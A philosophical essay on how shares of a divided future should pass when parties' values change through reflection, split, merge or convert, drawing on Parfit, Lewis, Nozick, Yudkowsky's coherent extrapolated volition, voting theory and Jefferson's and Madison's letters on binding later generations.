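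Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a related account, in which people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes having a coherent and unified set of desires. Smith also holds that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, A, B and C would all have the same idealised values, and the percentages in their agreement would hardly matter. The idealised-values rule makes a difference to a division only if the parties' idealised values would at least partly differ.

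Lonnie's case is easy because his aim, to feel better, never changes. B could make the same kind of mistake by filling its galaxies with machines that it believes are happy but that feel nothing. A successor that discovered this and switched the machines off would clearly be serving B's original values. But reflection may also lead B to value knowledge for its own sake instead of pleasure, and then there is no fixed aim by which to judge the old view a mistake.

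In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch raised a more general doubt, in a passage gwern quotes in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post on this debate. People check a watch's battery because a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the right time. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a failing battery would do no harm. Similarly, if there is an independent truth about value, B has an excellent reason to improve its thinking. But then reflection reveals that truth, which B may never have wanted, and A and C should be heading for it too. If instead things are valuable for B because B wants them, it is unclear why B's improved wants should outrank its current ones. Railton can reply that people want things for what they really are, so a want based on a false belief misses its object. That is a good reply for Lonnie and the unfeeling machines, but it doesn't obviously extend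 to a change of ends.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole, looking for a goal to give a superintelligent AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for the wrong box. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is to have the other box. Humanity's volition is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, has the AI act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes would predictably agree.

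Yudkowsky expected extrapolations to diverge and named three ways one person's could go wrong. Spread means the person might end up wanting any of several things, depending on chance or on details nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. If the distance is long, they would find it incomprehensible. He thought that where there is a lot of spread, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide.

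Yudkowsky proposed that when people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI should weigh how strong and how settled they are, so that a firm 10% of humanity might offset a half-hearted, muddled 60%. Steering towards one particular future should require much more agreement than ruling one out. If humanity's distant selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody can follow now, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists. Yudkowsky soon doubted whether these weights should be built into the starting design, but he kept the principle that an AI must never force an answer. Since there may be nothing that humanity wants, the AI should stop if people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere.

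Waiting is harder in a division. C's galaxies could stand empty until C decided what it wanted, but if it never decided, its 20% would be worth nothing to it. Yudkowsky also doesn't mind if different starting designs lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard, as long as each gives people a good place to live. Parties who have bargained over percentages probably would mind.

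Yudkowsky also argues against starting with a division. If the AI extrapolated each individual separately, its designers would have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and nobody could correct their mistakes later. Humanity as a whole could still choose to divide itself up, but the parts could not revise a division once it was made. This is a serious objection to any permanent allocation of galaxies. But he concedes that an extrapolated majority of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which gives a party of C's size a reason to prefer a guaranteed share.

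### Whether there is one idealised viewpoint

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether an ideal advisor could compare the different lives a person might lead, as its role requires. Some of what matters about a life can be learned only by living it. If the advisor lives them all in turn, the earlier lives will change how it experiences the later ones. Village life is different for someone who remembers being an emperor. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, it judges each without knowing the others, and nothing guarantees that its verdicts will be consistent.

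gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an advisor that never errs, a standard no ethical theory could meet. Another reply, from the discussion of the same post, is that two lives are simply incomparable if some well-informed selves would recommend one and some the other, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. This is sensible as an account of a person's good. But an enforcer that has to release a galaxy for one use or another can't act on "incomparable".

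Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) summary, the first is that a person may not care about what their ideal advisor cares about. To understand how a blunt woman's remarks hurt her friends, her advisor must be able to feel for them. If she can't, its recommendations may leave her unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate would be unmoved to learn that an imaginary version of themselves who loves it would order the pie. The second objection is that the advisor would need to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness from the inside. Anyone flexible enough to do that may no longer have a character that would lead them to prefer one life over the other.

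Norlin points out that this makes such an advisor hard to imagine but doesn't prove one impossible, and that both objections apply only to full information. An advisor who knew everything the woman herself could know might avoid them. Rosati also objected that these theories tie people to their current motives, although people can have ideals about the kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that such ideals are already among a person's motives. This answer suits B quite well if its founders hoped to outgrow their first ideas about pleasure, but much less well a party that had no such hope.

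The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry further by imagining a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something for which humans have no concept. He says they are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. Carlsmith doubts that this settles whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

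There may also be many galaxy Joes. Carlsmith argues that reasonable ways of informing and improving the same person could lead to very different values, because the effect of a book or an experience depends on what came before it. Railton had already noticed this problem in a footnote, where he suggests building up the fully informed self through a long series of small changes in belief. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

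### Two routes from the same start

Suppose that C cared equally about pleasure and real achievement when it signed for its 20%. As part of its reflection, everyone in C will read a book arguing that pleasure is worthless unless it comes from something real. They will also spend a year in an experience machine, which stimulates the brain to produce whatever experiences the user would most enjoy. Let *w* be the weight C gives to achievement and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to pleasure, with *w* starting at 0.5. People are usually easier to persuade of what they already half believe, so let each item shift *w* by 0.6 times the weight C already gives to the side that item favours, keeping *w* between 0 and 1.

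If the book comes first, *w* rises by 0.6 × 0.5, to 0.8. Pleasure then has a weight of 0.2, so the machine lowers *w* by only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, to 0.68. If the machine comes first, *w* falls to 0.2, and the book then raises it to 0.32.

| Weight on achievement | Start | After the first item | After the second item | After repeating both in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, then machine | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1 |
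| Machine, then book | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 |

After two rounds, one version of C wants its galaxies full of explorers and builders, and the other wants them full of experience machines. Neither the book nor the machine can now change either version's mind. Both have had the same information, so we can't choose between them by giving them more of it.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that sympathy for a view makes people easier to persuade of it. If each item always shifted *w* by the same amount, the order would make no difference. The result also depends on the starting point, since a party that began at 0.8 would reach 1 in either order. In this model, order matters most for an undecided party, which also has the most reason to reflect.

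At the signing, C could have gone either way, so it is hard to see how either version could be what C already wanted. If the share goes to whichever version comes about, then whoever sets C's reading list decides how a fifth of the future is used. Giving each version 10% seems fairer, but only one of them will ever exist, so half the share would be reserved for people who never exist. The remaining option is to let C use its galaxies only in ways that both versions would accept. Carlsmith thinks this kind of agreement is worth something, since none of his plausible idealised selves would devote the world to eating bricks. Both versions of C would presumably object to galaxies full of misery, but they disagree about nearly everything C might want to build.

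### Telling reflection from corruption

An agreement could set conditions on which changes of values it accepts, for example that the party would have approved of the process under its earlier values. Requiring approval of the result would be too strict. Yudkowsky observes that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But people can approve a process without foreseeing its results. When the Mormon Church gave up polygamy under federal pressure, it did so by a procedure its members already accepted. The condition can also exclude good changes. If a sect disapproves of any inquiry that might question its scripture, a member whose values change after stumbling on proof that the text was forged counts as corrupted.

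L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests a deeper problem with consulting a party's earlier view. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about most. Paul's examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. Someone who has never been a vampire can't know what it would be like, and the vampires who say they are content have already had their preferences changed. Paul concludes that people can choose such experiences to find out who they will become. C could approve its year in the machine on that basis. But approving of finding out does not amount to endorsing whatever one finds, and C's approval would apply equally to both orders.

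Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who have some grasp of the values they are trying to acquire. A student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music can't yet hear what is good in it, but has an inkling and knows it is inadequate. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, because they rest on a value that the person expects to understand better later. On this account, the student's earlier approval is real but partial, and the student treats the later self's judgment as the standard. This is probably the best case for calling a successor the same party seen more clearly, since the earlier party was already trying to reach the later view. But it covers only changes that the party was trying to make, and a recruit to a cult may try just as sincerely to acquire the cult's values.

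Approval at each step doesn't solve the problem either. The forum post *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* describes a series of small changes that are each neutral to the person but together transform them. The post also describes two meat-eaters who want to become vegan. Leela would be glad afterwards, while Morty would regret it. Requiring approval afterwards as well would exclude Morty's change, but later approval is easy to get. Yudkowsky notes in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't want anyone to count that in its favour. Sometimes a person would regret either choice. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't.

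A second condition is that the later view can explain where the earlier one went wrong. Charles Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993) defends something like this, arguing that we can show one view to be better than another by explaining the move to it as the removal of an error. The condition works well for a party that discovers its machines feel nothing. But an effective cult also gives its converts a thorough account of what they used to get wrong, and Parfit's Russian could easily explain his youthful socialism as naivety. The condition can also exclude a harmless change, such as that of Nickel's teenager, who went online and came to value open access without having made any earlier mistake.

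Parties to a division also have a special reason to insist that no outsider manipulated the change. If A persuaded C to adopt A's values, those values would shape 70% of the future instead of 50%. But values can be corrupted without a manipulator, as they can be by heroin addiction, and C could get lost in its experience machines on its own. Deliberate influence also does not always corrupt values, since abolitionists deliberately used emotional appeals to change how people felt about slavery.

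Carlsmith discusses a test for separating persuasion from manipulation, which he credits to a conversation with Carl Shulman. Under this test, being convinced counts for little if the speaker could have used the same method to convince people of anything. But people grow attached to whatever home town they have, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the attachment suspect. A message might also pass the test and still take over a mind because of its content. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape* concedes that its model, which records only how each set of values rates the others, can't distinguish the abolition of slavery from brainwashing.

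Both versions of C can pass all three conditions. C approved of the book and the machine in advance, and nobody manipulated C. Even so, the builders can say that the machine overwhelmed the other version's judgment before it had learned to think about pleasure, and the machine-dwellers can say that a clever book spoiled the builders' first experience of real bliss. The conditions would still be worth having, because a change that failed all of them would be very hard to defend.

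### What the rule settles

The idealised-values rule gives a clear answer wherever all reasonable procedures agree. Under this rule, B keeps its share when it corrects a factual mistake, however much its plans change as a result, but a version of B that a rival has drugged into submission does not get the share. Under the membership rule, that version would get the share, because the drugged people are still B's people.

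The rule could also award the share to values that nobody holds. If an AI concluded that B's members would want galaxy Joe's patterns of light after a million years of thought, it would have to start building them even over the objections of everyone in B. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes in ordinary life past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' own good. He allows that a powerful AI calls for different precautions. Still, B's members have a much better claim to values they have reached themselves than to values that A, C or an enforcer has computed for them.

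The result also depends on who chooses the procedure for reflection. B could choose using the opinions about reflection it held at the signing, but the rule would then be a fixed-values rule for those opinions, which may be as mistaken as any others. Carlsmith argues that appealing to B's better-informed opinions is circular, because someone must first decide how to inform them, and nearly any procedure can produce people who approve of it. Leaving the choice to neutral experts would bring in the experts' own values, since the facts don't determine how much weight to give simplicity, empathy or a cool head. Reflection also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion.

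The parties would therefore have to bargain over procedures for reflection as well as shares of the future, and each would like the others to reflect in ways that lead towards its own view. As a check on this, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, so he looks for advice that he would accept from them. Under a similar rule, A could demand of C only a procedure that A would accept for itself. That would stop A from setting a reading list for C alone, but they would still have to agree on the order of the steps, such as whether the book comes before the machine.

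## Splits and mergers: how a share could pass to several successors or to one

C could have reflected in either of two orders, but only one of the two resulting versions of C would ever have existed. If a party's members reflect separately, two versions of it may exist at once. Suppose that two thirds of B's members come to think that the finest pleasure is a kind of calm, and the other third that it is a kind of ecstasy. Each branch then claims B's 30% share.

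### One original, two successors

Philosophers have mostly discussed splits by imagining an operation. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit recalls that David Wiggins's version drew him into philosophy. In Parfit's own version, the patient is one of identical triplets. An accident destroys his body and his brothers' brains, so surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body. Each of the two people who wake up believes he is the patient, seems to remember the patient's life and has his character. The full operation will probably never be possible, but surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres of some epileptic patients, who then seemed to have two separate streams of consciousness.

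It is hard to say what happens to the patient. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so he would survive if only one of the transplants worked, and it would be odd if he died because both worked. He can't be just one of the two, because the halves are alike and nothing could make him one rather than the other. He can't be both either, because then the man on the left would be the man on the right. The two have separate minds, and they could live on opposite sides of the world and meet years later without recognising each other.

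By the same reasoning, at most one of the branches can be B. If both were B, they would be the same party, although each wants to use galaxies in a way that the other thinks second-rate.

Parfit concludes that the patient is neither man and that this hardly matters. Each man's relation to the patient would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed, so it lacks nothing that survival requires. Regarding division as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled one's lifespan as death. The only difference is that the extra years run at the same time. The French Socialist Party split in 1881, and Parfit thinks that, as with his reconvened club, there may be no fact about whether it ended or continued as one of the two new parties. But anyone who owed the old party money would still have needed to know whom to pay.

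Although both men can have all of the patient's memories and character, B's two branches can't both have all of B's galaxies. Parfit mentions other goods that two successors can't both have in full. A woman who loved the patient might love both men, but she could not give each of them her undivided attention. If the patient's great ambition was to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both men to write it. Parfit treats these as practical drawbacks of dividing. In a division of the future, this kind of conflict is the main difficulty, because if each branch received B's full 30%, the shares would add up to 130% of the resources.

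One response is to shrink everybody's claim in proportion. Each branch would get about 23%, A would get 38% and C 15%. B's branches would then hold 46% between them, and A and C would have smaller shares even though they had done nothing. A and C could fairly reply that they promised 30% to B and that B's internal quarrels are its own affair. Parfit's view explains why both branches have a good claim to be B's successors, but it gives A and C no reason to accept smaller shares so that the second branch can have a full one.

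How the branches should share the 30% depends on what B is. Parfit stipulates that half of the patient's brain can support his whole psychology, but a third of B's members may not be able to carry on the whole of B. If B is a tradition, each branch may have all of its doctrines and archives, which suggests 15% each. If B is a body of people, the smaller branch is only a third of it, which suggests 20% and 10%.

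### Two parties from the start

The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, defends a different account of the operation, in which two people existed all along. They shared one body and every thought until the surgeons separated them, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this account, nobody has to become two people, so the problem about identity disappears.

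Parfit objects that this misdescribes what people want. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the operation and the other lives for decades. The one who died wanted to survive, and the survival of someone who once shared his body seems a poor substitute. Lewis replies that the two could not have had separate wishes before the operation, because they thought with the same brain. The closest they could come to the ordinary wish to survive was a plural wish, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Lewis thinks the weak wish contains what matters. If the strong one did, even the man who lives for decades would lack what he wanted, which seems false.

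On this account, B's founders signed for both branches at once. If they had no idea that a split was coming, they can't have meant the share for one branch rather than the other, so a tribunal would gain nothing by searching their letters for a preference. It would still have to choose between a weak reading of their wishes, which one branch could satisfy by taking all 30%, and a strong reading, which requires something for each. Lewis's argument for the weak wish is less persuasive here because a branch left with no galaxies, unlike the man who dies, would still be around to complain.

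B's branches might also try to use Lewis's account to get more than 30%. Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people about to share a cherry pie. A first slice, one sixth of the pie, gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. One of the six then announces that doctors will divide them into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right, a hundred people are already sitting in that chair. Giving them the whole pie takes 160 units from the other five diners and gives each of the hundred 31 more, or 3,100 in total. Anyone who wants to maximize total happiness and counts every person therefore has to give them the whole pie.

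By the same argument, B could have announced at the signing that it would one day split into a hundred schools, and demanded a hundred parties' worth of resources. It could also have based such a demand on slow drift. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and whose psychology changes completely every 137 years. On Lewis's account, every 137-year stretch of that life is a person. Briggs and Nolan point out that infinitely many people may therefore be present at his three-hundredth birthday. If A, B and C all drift in this way, each was infinitely many parties when it signed, and counting parties can't determine what percentage each should get.

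Lewis himself proposed counting only the people who are distinct at the time in question, which brings the number at the table back to six. Briggs and Nolan think this is too parochial for a moral theory that has to weigh what is good across all of time. But it suits a bargain, which the parties make on a particular day with whoever is there. Since three parties signed, Lewis's account gives both branches some reason to expect a part of B's 30%, but no reason to expect more than 30% between them.

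### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's theory gives the whole of the original's identity to one successor, its closest continuer. This is the candidate with the most continuity with the original, as long as that is enough. Harold Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, discusses Nozick's main example, the Vienna Circle of philosophers, which the Nazis drove into exile. Nozick supposes that the Circle had twenty members, and that three of them reached Istanbul and kept meeting there throughout the war. In 1943 the three hear that all the others are dead, and declare themselves the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others had reached the United States and had kept meeting too. They happily concede that the American group is the Vienna Circle and that they are only its Istanbul offshoot.

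If closeness is measured by membership, B's larger branch gets the 30% and the smaller gets nothing. A measure based on values could instead give the smaller branch the whole share, if it had stayed much closer to B's original beliefs. Even with a settled measure, small differences can have large effects, since a branch with 51% of the members would take the whole share. If the branches were exactly equal, neither would be the closest, and nobody would hold the 30%. Parfit makes a related complaint about Nozick's claim that he would care equally about any closest continuer that was close enough. On that view, replacing a few brain cells could reduce his concern from full to much less.

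The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that whether I survive can't depend on who else is around. Parfit illustrates this with a machine that destroys a man's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If surviving requires having only one successor, the man lives on there until scientists near Jupiter build another replica. He then ceases to exist, although the people around him notice nothing. Williams asked how, on Nozick's theory, my reason to fear for some future person could depend on whether someone with a better claim to be me had been killed. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, a reader, David Gordon, answered that the principle behind this question was only a philosopher's theory. Williams thought it was part of the everyday outlook but allowed that Nozick could still be right.

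Whatever people ordinarily think about survival, they readily accept that a share can depend on who else is around. An heir's portion of an estate, for example, depends on how many other heirs are alive. Noonan's reading of the Vienna Circle case fits a share better than Nozick's does. Noonan thinks that the Istanbul philosophers claimed a title in 1943 and turned out to be wrong, but that what existed in Istanbul was the same whatever was going on in America. A share of the future is also a title, which a group can lose without ceasing to exist.

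A rule of this kind could still give people terrible incentives. If the larger branch died out and the survivors inherited, the smaller branch would gain 30 percentage points under the closest-continuer rule, 20 if the branches had divided the share by membership, and 15 if they had divided it equally. Passing a dead branch's portion to A and C would only give them the same incentive. Mistakes would also do serious harm. If the smaller branch had heard nothing from the larger one for five thousand years, it might take possession of B's galaxies in good faith and use them up before a message from the larger branch arrived.

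### Dividing B's share

The possible settlements of B's split, in percentages of all the resources, are as follows.

| Rule | Larger branch | Smaller branch | Both branches | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by membership | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Equal division between the branches | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Closest continuer takes all | 30 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Equal re-division among all four parties | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

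Equal re-division could appeal to people who no longer remember why A once got half. It raises the combined share of B's branches from 30% to 50%. Of that 20-point gain, 3.3 points come from equalizing the shares, since an equal division among the three original parties would have given B 33.3%, and the other 16.7 come from B's split.

B's members could also collect the 50% by inventing a doctrinal dispute and splitting in two. If B splits into *n* branches while A and C stay whole, the branches together receive *n*/(*n* + 2) of everything, which is 60% for three branches and 83% for ten. A and C would soon start splitting as well. The splitting might stop once every individual was a separate party with an equal share, but not if individuals could copy themselves.

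Voting theorists know this problem well. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for voting rules called independence of clones. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks together, with nobody else in between. Under a rule that passes, adding or removing clones doesn't change the other candidates' chances.

Many familiar voting rules fail independence of clones, since adding a similar candidate can hurt its own side under some rules and help it under others. Suppose 55 voters prefer X to Y and 45 prefer Y to X. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, X wins. But if a candidate similar to X enters and takes 25 of X's 55 votes, Y wins with 45. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, so X again beats Y, by 55 to 45. But if a copy of Y enters and every voter ranks it just below Y, Y wins with 145 points, while X gets 110 and the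 copy gets 45.

For a division of the future, the equivalent test is that a party's splitting up or reuniting should not change what the other parties hold. Equal re-division fails this test in the same direction as the Borda count, while the other rules in the table pass. The parallel is inexact because an election usually has one winner and a division has several. In both cases, though, passing the test has the practical advantage that nobody has to judge whether a split is sincere. If B's branches can never get more than 30% between them, a staged quarrel can't reduce what A and C hold.

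The test protects A and C, but not B's members from one another. If the branches divide B's share equally, a single dissenter could leave and take 15% of the future. If B's share were re-divided every time somebody left, a group that had already left could gain by splitting again. For example, a smaller branch with a third of B's members could split in two. Each of the three branches would then get 10%, and that third of the members would control two thirds of B's share. An agreement could prevent these later rounds by letting each branch divide only its own portion, but the first dissenter would still get 15%.

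Division by membership gives a dissenter one member's portion, but a branch can enlarge its portion by copying its members. Suppose B holds a 30% share and has 900 members, who split into branches of 600 and 300, and each of the 300 makes two copies. If copies count as members, that branch now has 900 of B's 1,500 members, and its portion rises from 10% to 18%. To prevent this, the agreement could fix each original member's portion at the signing and pass it to all of that member's heirs and copies jointly. Inheritance lawyers call a similar arrangement *per stirpes*.

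The closest-continuer rule removes any gain from staging a split, but it heavily penalizes people who honestly disagree. Members of the smaller branch would lose their whole share by saying what they had come to believe. They would do better to keep quiet, stay in B and try to take it over from within.

### Combining A's and C's shares

Parfit also imagines the reverse of division, in which two people's bodies grow together while they sleep and one person wakes up. If one of them admired Palladio and meant to visit Venice, and the other admired Giotto and meant to visit Padua, the new person has both plans and can carry out both. If one loved Wagner and voted socialist while the other hated Wagner and voted conservative, the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter." The new person can't be identical to both originals. Parfit thinks whether either should dread the change depends partly on how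 much of what they value survives it.

If A and C merge, their shares can add up to 70%. If they still want different things, they might compromise, for instance by maximising a weighted sum of what each used to want. Aims like Venice and Padua would survive such a compromise well. If their aims cancel each other out, the merged party would have little use for its 70%. That is a good reason for A and C not to merge, but it doesn't justify giving B any of their galaxies.

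A rule that re-divided everything equally among the remaining parties would give the merged party 50% and B the other 50%. A already had 50%, so merging with C would add nothing, while B would gain 20 points because two other parties had stopped disagreeing. A and C would naturally stay separate in name and hide their agreement. The rule would therefore reward them for staging a quarrel, just as it rewards B for staging one. Adding the shares removes both incentives, because the members' total is the same however many parties they claim to be.

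B has one reasonable objection to adding A's and C's shares together. It may have accepted 30% only because A and C were rivals who would keep each other in check, and a single neighbour with 70% of the resources could be dangerous. This objection is to the merged party's power rather than its wealth, so the agreement could limit that power directly, for instance by not letting the merged party control whatever enforces the boundaries.

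### Converts

Suppose that instead of B splitting over pleasure, half of its members become convinced that A was right. Under the membership rule, they take their half of B's share with them, so 65% of the resources go to A's values, 15% to B's and still 20% to C's. Under the fixed-values rule, B's remaining believers keep the full 30% and A's values stay at 50%. Each remaining believer then has twice as much as before, and the converts have no say over B's share.

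Under the succession rule, 80% goes to A's values if the converts win control of B by its own procedures; otherwise the figure stays at 50%. Under the idealised-values rule, the result depends on the values B would have reached through the right kind of reflection, however many members have converted. By that standard, the converts might be mistaken, or the whole of B's share might have to follow them, including the part that belongs to members who have never changed their minds.

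Under the membership rule, A's values gain three percentage points of the future for each tenth of B's members who convert to A. A would therefore have strong reason to send missionaries, and some reason to send dishonest ones. The fixed-values rule removes that incentive, but B's remaining believers would gain whenever somebody left, and the last of them would control 30% of the future. They might start accusing one another of heresy. Anyone with doubts would have a strong motive to keep reciting the old creed, so the rule would need an enforcer who could tell whether people believed what they recited.

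Under the membership rule, individuals neither gain nor lose resources by changing their minds, so they have no reason to lie about what they believe. This is a considerable advantage when the arrangement depends on people reflecting honestly. C may be dissatisfied, though, because it signed when A's values had a 50% share and they now have 65%. If C wanted B's values as a counterweight, the fixed-values rule would have served it much better.

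### When everyone agrees

If conversion continued until all members of A, B and C wanted the same things, the percentages would usually stop mattering. Under the membership rule, a new split of 90, 5 and 5 would change nothing that anybody cared about, because every galaxy would be used to promote the same values whoever held it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection will lead people to agree this completely, but a signatory who expected it to would have little reason to bargain over shares.

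The agreement has to be about what should happen, not just about what kind of thing is worth wanting. If everybody came to believe that people should get as much as possible for their own descendants, they would hold the same principle but still compete as fiercely as ever. Kant jokes about this in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Francis I declares that he wants what his brother Charles V wants, namely Milan. A few holdouts can also matter a great deal. If one in a hundred members of B keeps the old beliefs, those holdouts direct 0.3% of the resources under the membership rule and 30% under the fixed-values rule.

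Under the fixed-values rule, the division still matters even if the parties come to agree completely. If A, B and C all converged on a view that none of them held at the signing, the enforcer would keep dividing the galaxies 50, 30 and 20 among three sets of values that no one still held, even if everyone alive asked it to stop.

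## Arguments about past commitments: whether an earlier view may bind a later one

Most kinds of agreement can end if everyone alive wants them to, because people who have made promises to one another can release one another. The case is harder when one party has changed its mind and another hasn't. What the changed party still owes then depends partly on whom it promised.

### Self-binding and promises

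Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. He was binding only himself, so he would have wronged nobody if he had worked himself loose once the ship was out of danger. If he had also promised Penelope to be home by winter, she would have had a right to his return, and only she could have released him from the promise.

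B's founders might accept three terms. The first limits B to 30% of the resources. The second forbids B from ever running simulated minds, a ban A insisted on because it fears that such minds would suffer. The third requires that B's galaxies always go to producing pleasure. Neither A nor C asked for this third term; the founders added it because they didn't trust their own successors. The second and third terms both restrict what B does with its share, but B owes the ban to A, while the pleasure clause is more like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't act on a later desire.

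A can release B from the ban whenever it likes, and B can go above 30% with the consent of whichever party would lose the difference. But nobody outside B has a right to hold it to the pleasure clause. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person can't be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind can also release. If the B that wants to drop the clause is the same party that adopted it, the clause has only as much force as B chooses to give it. If it is a different party, the founders were trying to bind someone else.

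Whether anyone can release B from the ban depends on the rule used to identify A. Under the membership rule, A's present people can release B, and under the succession rule A's institutions can. Under the fixed-values rule, B made its promise to A's values as they stood at the signing, and values can't release anyone from a promise. B is then like the wife of Parfit's Russian, who thinks that nobody alive can release her. The enforcer would have to maintain the ban even if A's people had stopped worrying about simulated minds centuries ago and no one still held the conviction behind it.

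A split makes release harder. If A divides into two branches, both have an interest in the ban, and B needs a release from each because it can't run simulated minds with respect to only one of them. If A and B merge, no release is needed because the ban disappears, much as a debt does when the debtor inherits the creditor's estate. C's claim to its 20% survives the merger.

B's successor can't consistently keep B's 30% share and reject everything else, including the 30% limit, by arguing that earlier views never bind later ones. That argument would also free A's and C's successors from their duty to leave B's share alone.

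B's successor could reject the ban without contradicting itself, but it may owe something in return. If A would have let B have only 27% without the ban, then B gained three percentage points by accepting it, and a successor that wants to run simulated minds should at least offer to give them back. B got nothing in exchange for the pleasure clause, so dropping it leaves the bargain with A and C unchanged, unless one of them signed partly because it liked what B was going to do.

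### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789) that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the principle "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without ruining it for whoever comes next. He thought that the dead have no rights over the earth, and that if a man could burden his land with debts for ever, he could spend several generations' income from it in his lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

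Jefferson worked out how long an obligation could last. He first imagined a generation whose members all come of age together at 21 and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and so on. Since real generations overlap, he then looked for the point at which most of the adults alive when a debt began would be dead. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths, he calculated that a society with 23,994 births a year would contain 348,417 people over 21, and that half of them would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that term, and that every law and constitution would lapse when it ended.

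One of Jefferson's examples is a loan from Genoa to the France of Louis XV. The lenders receive no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year for ever. They lose nothing by waiting, because at 5% compound interest the debt grows to about 2.53 times the original loan in 19 years, and 5% of that is about 12⅝% of the loan. Louis's contemporaries spend the money on food and drink, and the bill falls to people who had no part in the deal and who, Jefferson thinks, owe nothing.

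The majority that settled for the Milky Way made a somewhat similar deal. It gave up galaxies it would never have used, so any successors who want them must go without. By Jefferson's principle, those successors could disown the deal, but so could everybody else. The total utilitarians' title to the other galaxies would then lapse, as would the majority's title to this one. Jefferson says that where a society has no rules for dividing its land, the first occupants take it. In space, that rule would start the race that the division was meant to prevent.

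Jefferson's argument is stronger against the pleasure clause. He thought a nation could redirect land given long ago in perpetuity to the church, hospitals and colleges, because the donors had no power to dispose of it beyond their own time. Dedicating a fifth or a third of the universe forever to one idea of the good creates the same kind of endowment.

For Jefferson, though, obligations end because the people who made them die, not because they change their minds. If the signatories lived for ten thousand years, his term might never run out, however much their values changed. Someone who thinks a change of values resembles a death could count surviving values instead of surviving people. If B replaced 5% of its values each century, its term would be nearly 1,400 years. The party whose values changed fastest would then be free of its obligations first.

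### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* in February 1790. He liked the idea as a check on unfair burdens but doubted that it could work as a general rule. He wrote that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, they are entitled to it only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements should respect the conditions attached to them. The dead may also have borrowed for their descendants' benefit, for instance to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. Madison thought that obligations can pass to the living as long as the living don't owe more than they have received.

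Distant galaxies are about as close to a natural state as anything could be. B's founders didn't make or improve them, so they can't claim a say over their use on that ground. But if the agreement the founders made prevented a war, their successors benefit from it, like people whose ancestors borrowed to keep out an invader. This comparison supports the 30% limit, which was one of the terms that secured peace. It supports the ban on simulated minds only if A would otherwise have refused to sign, and it doesn't support the pleasure clause, because peace didn't depend on that clause.

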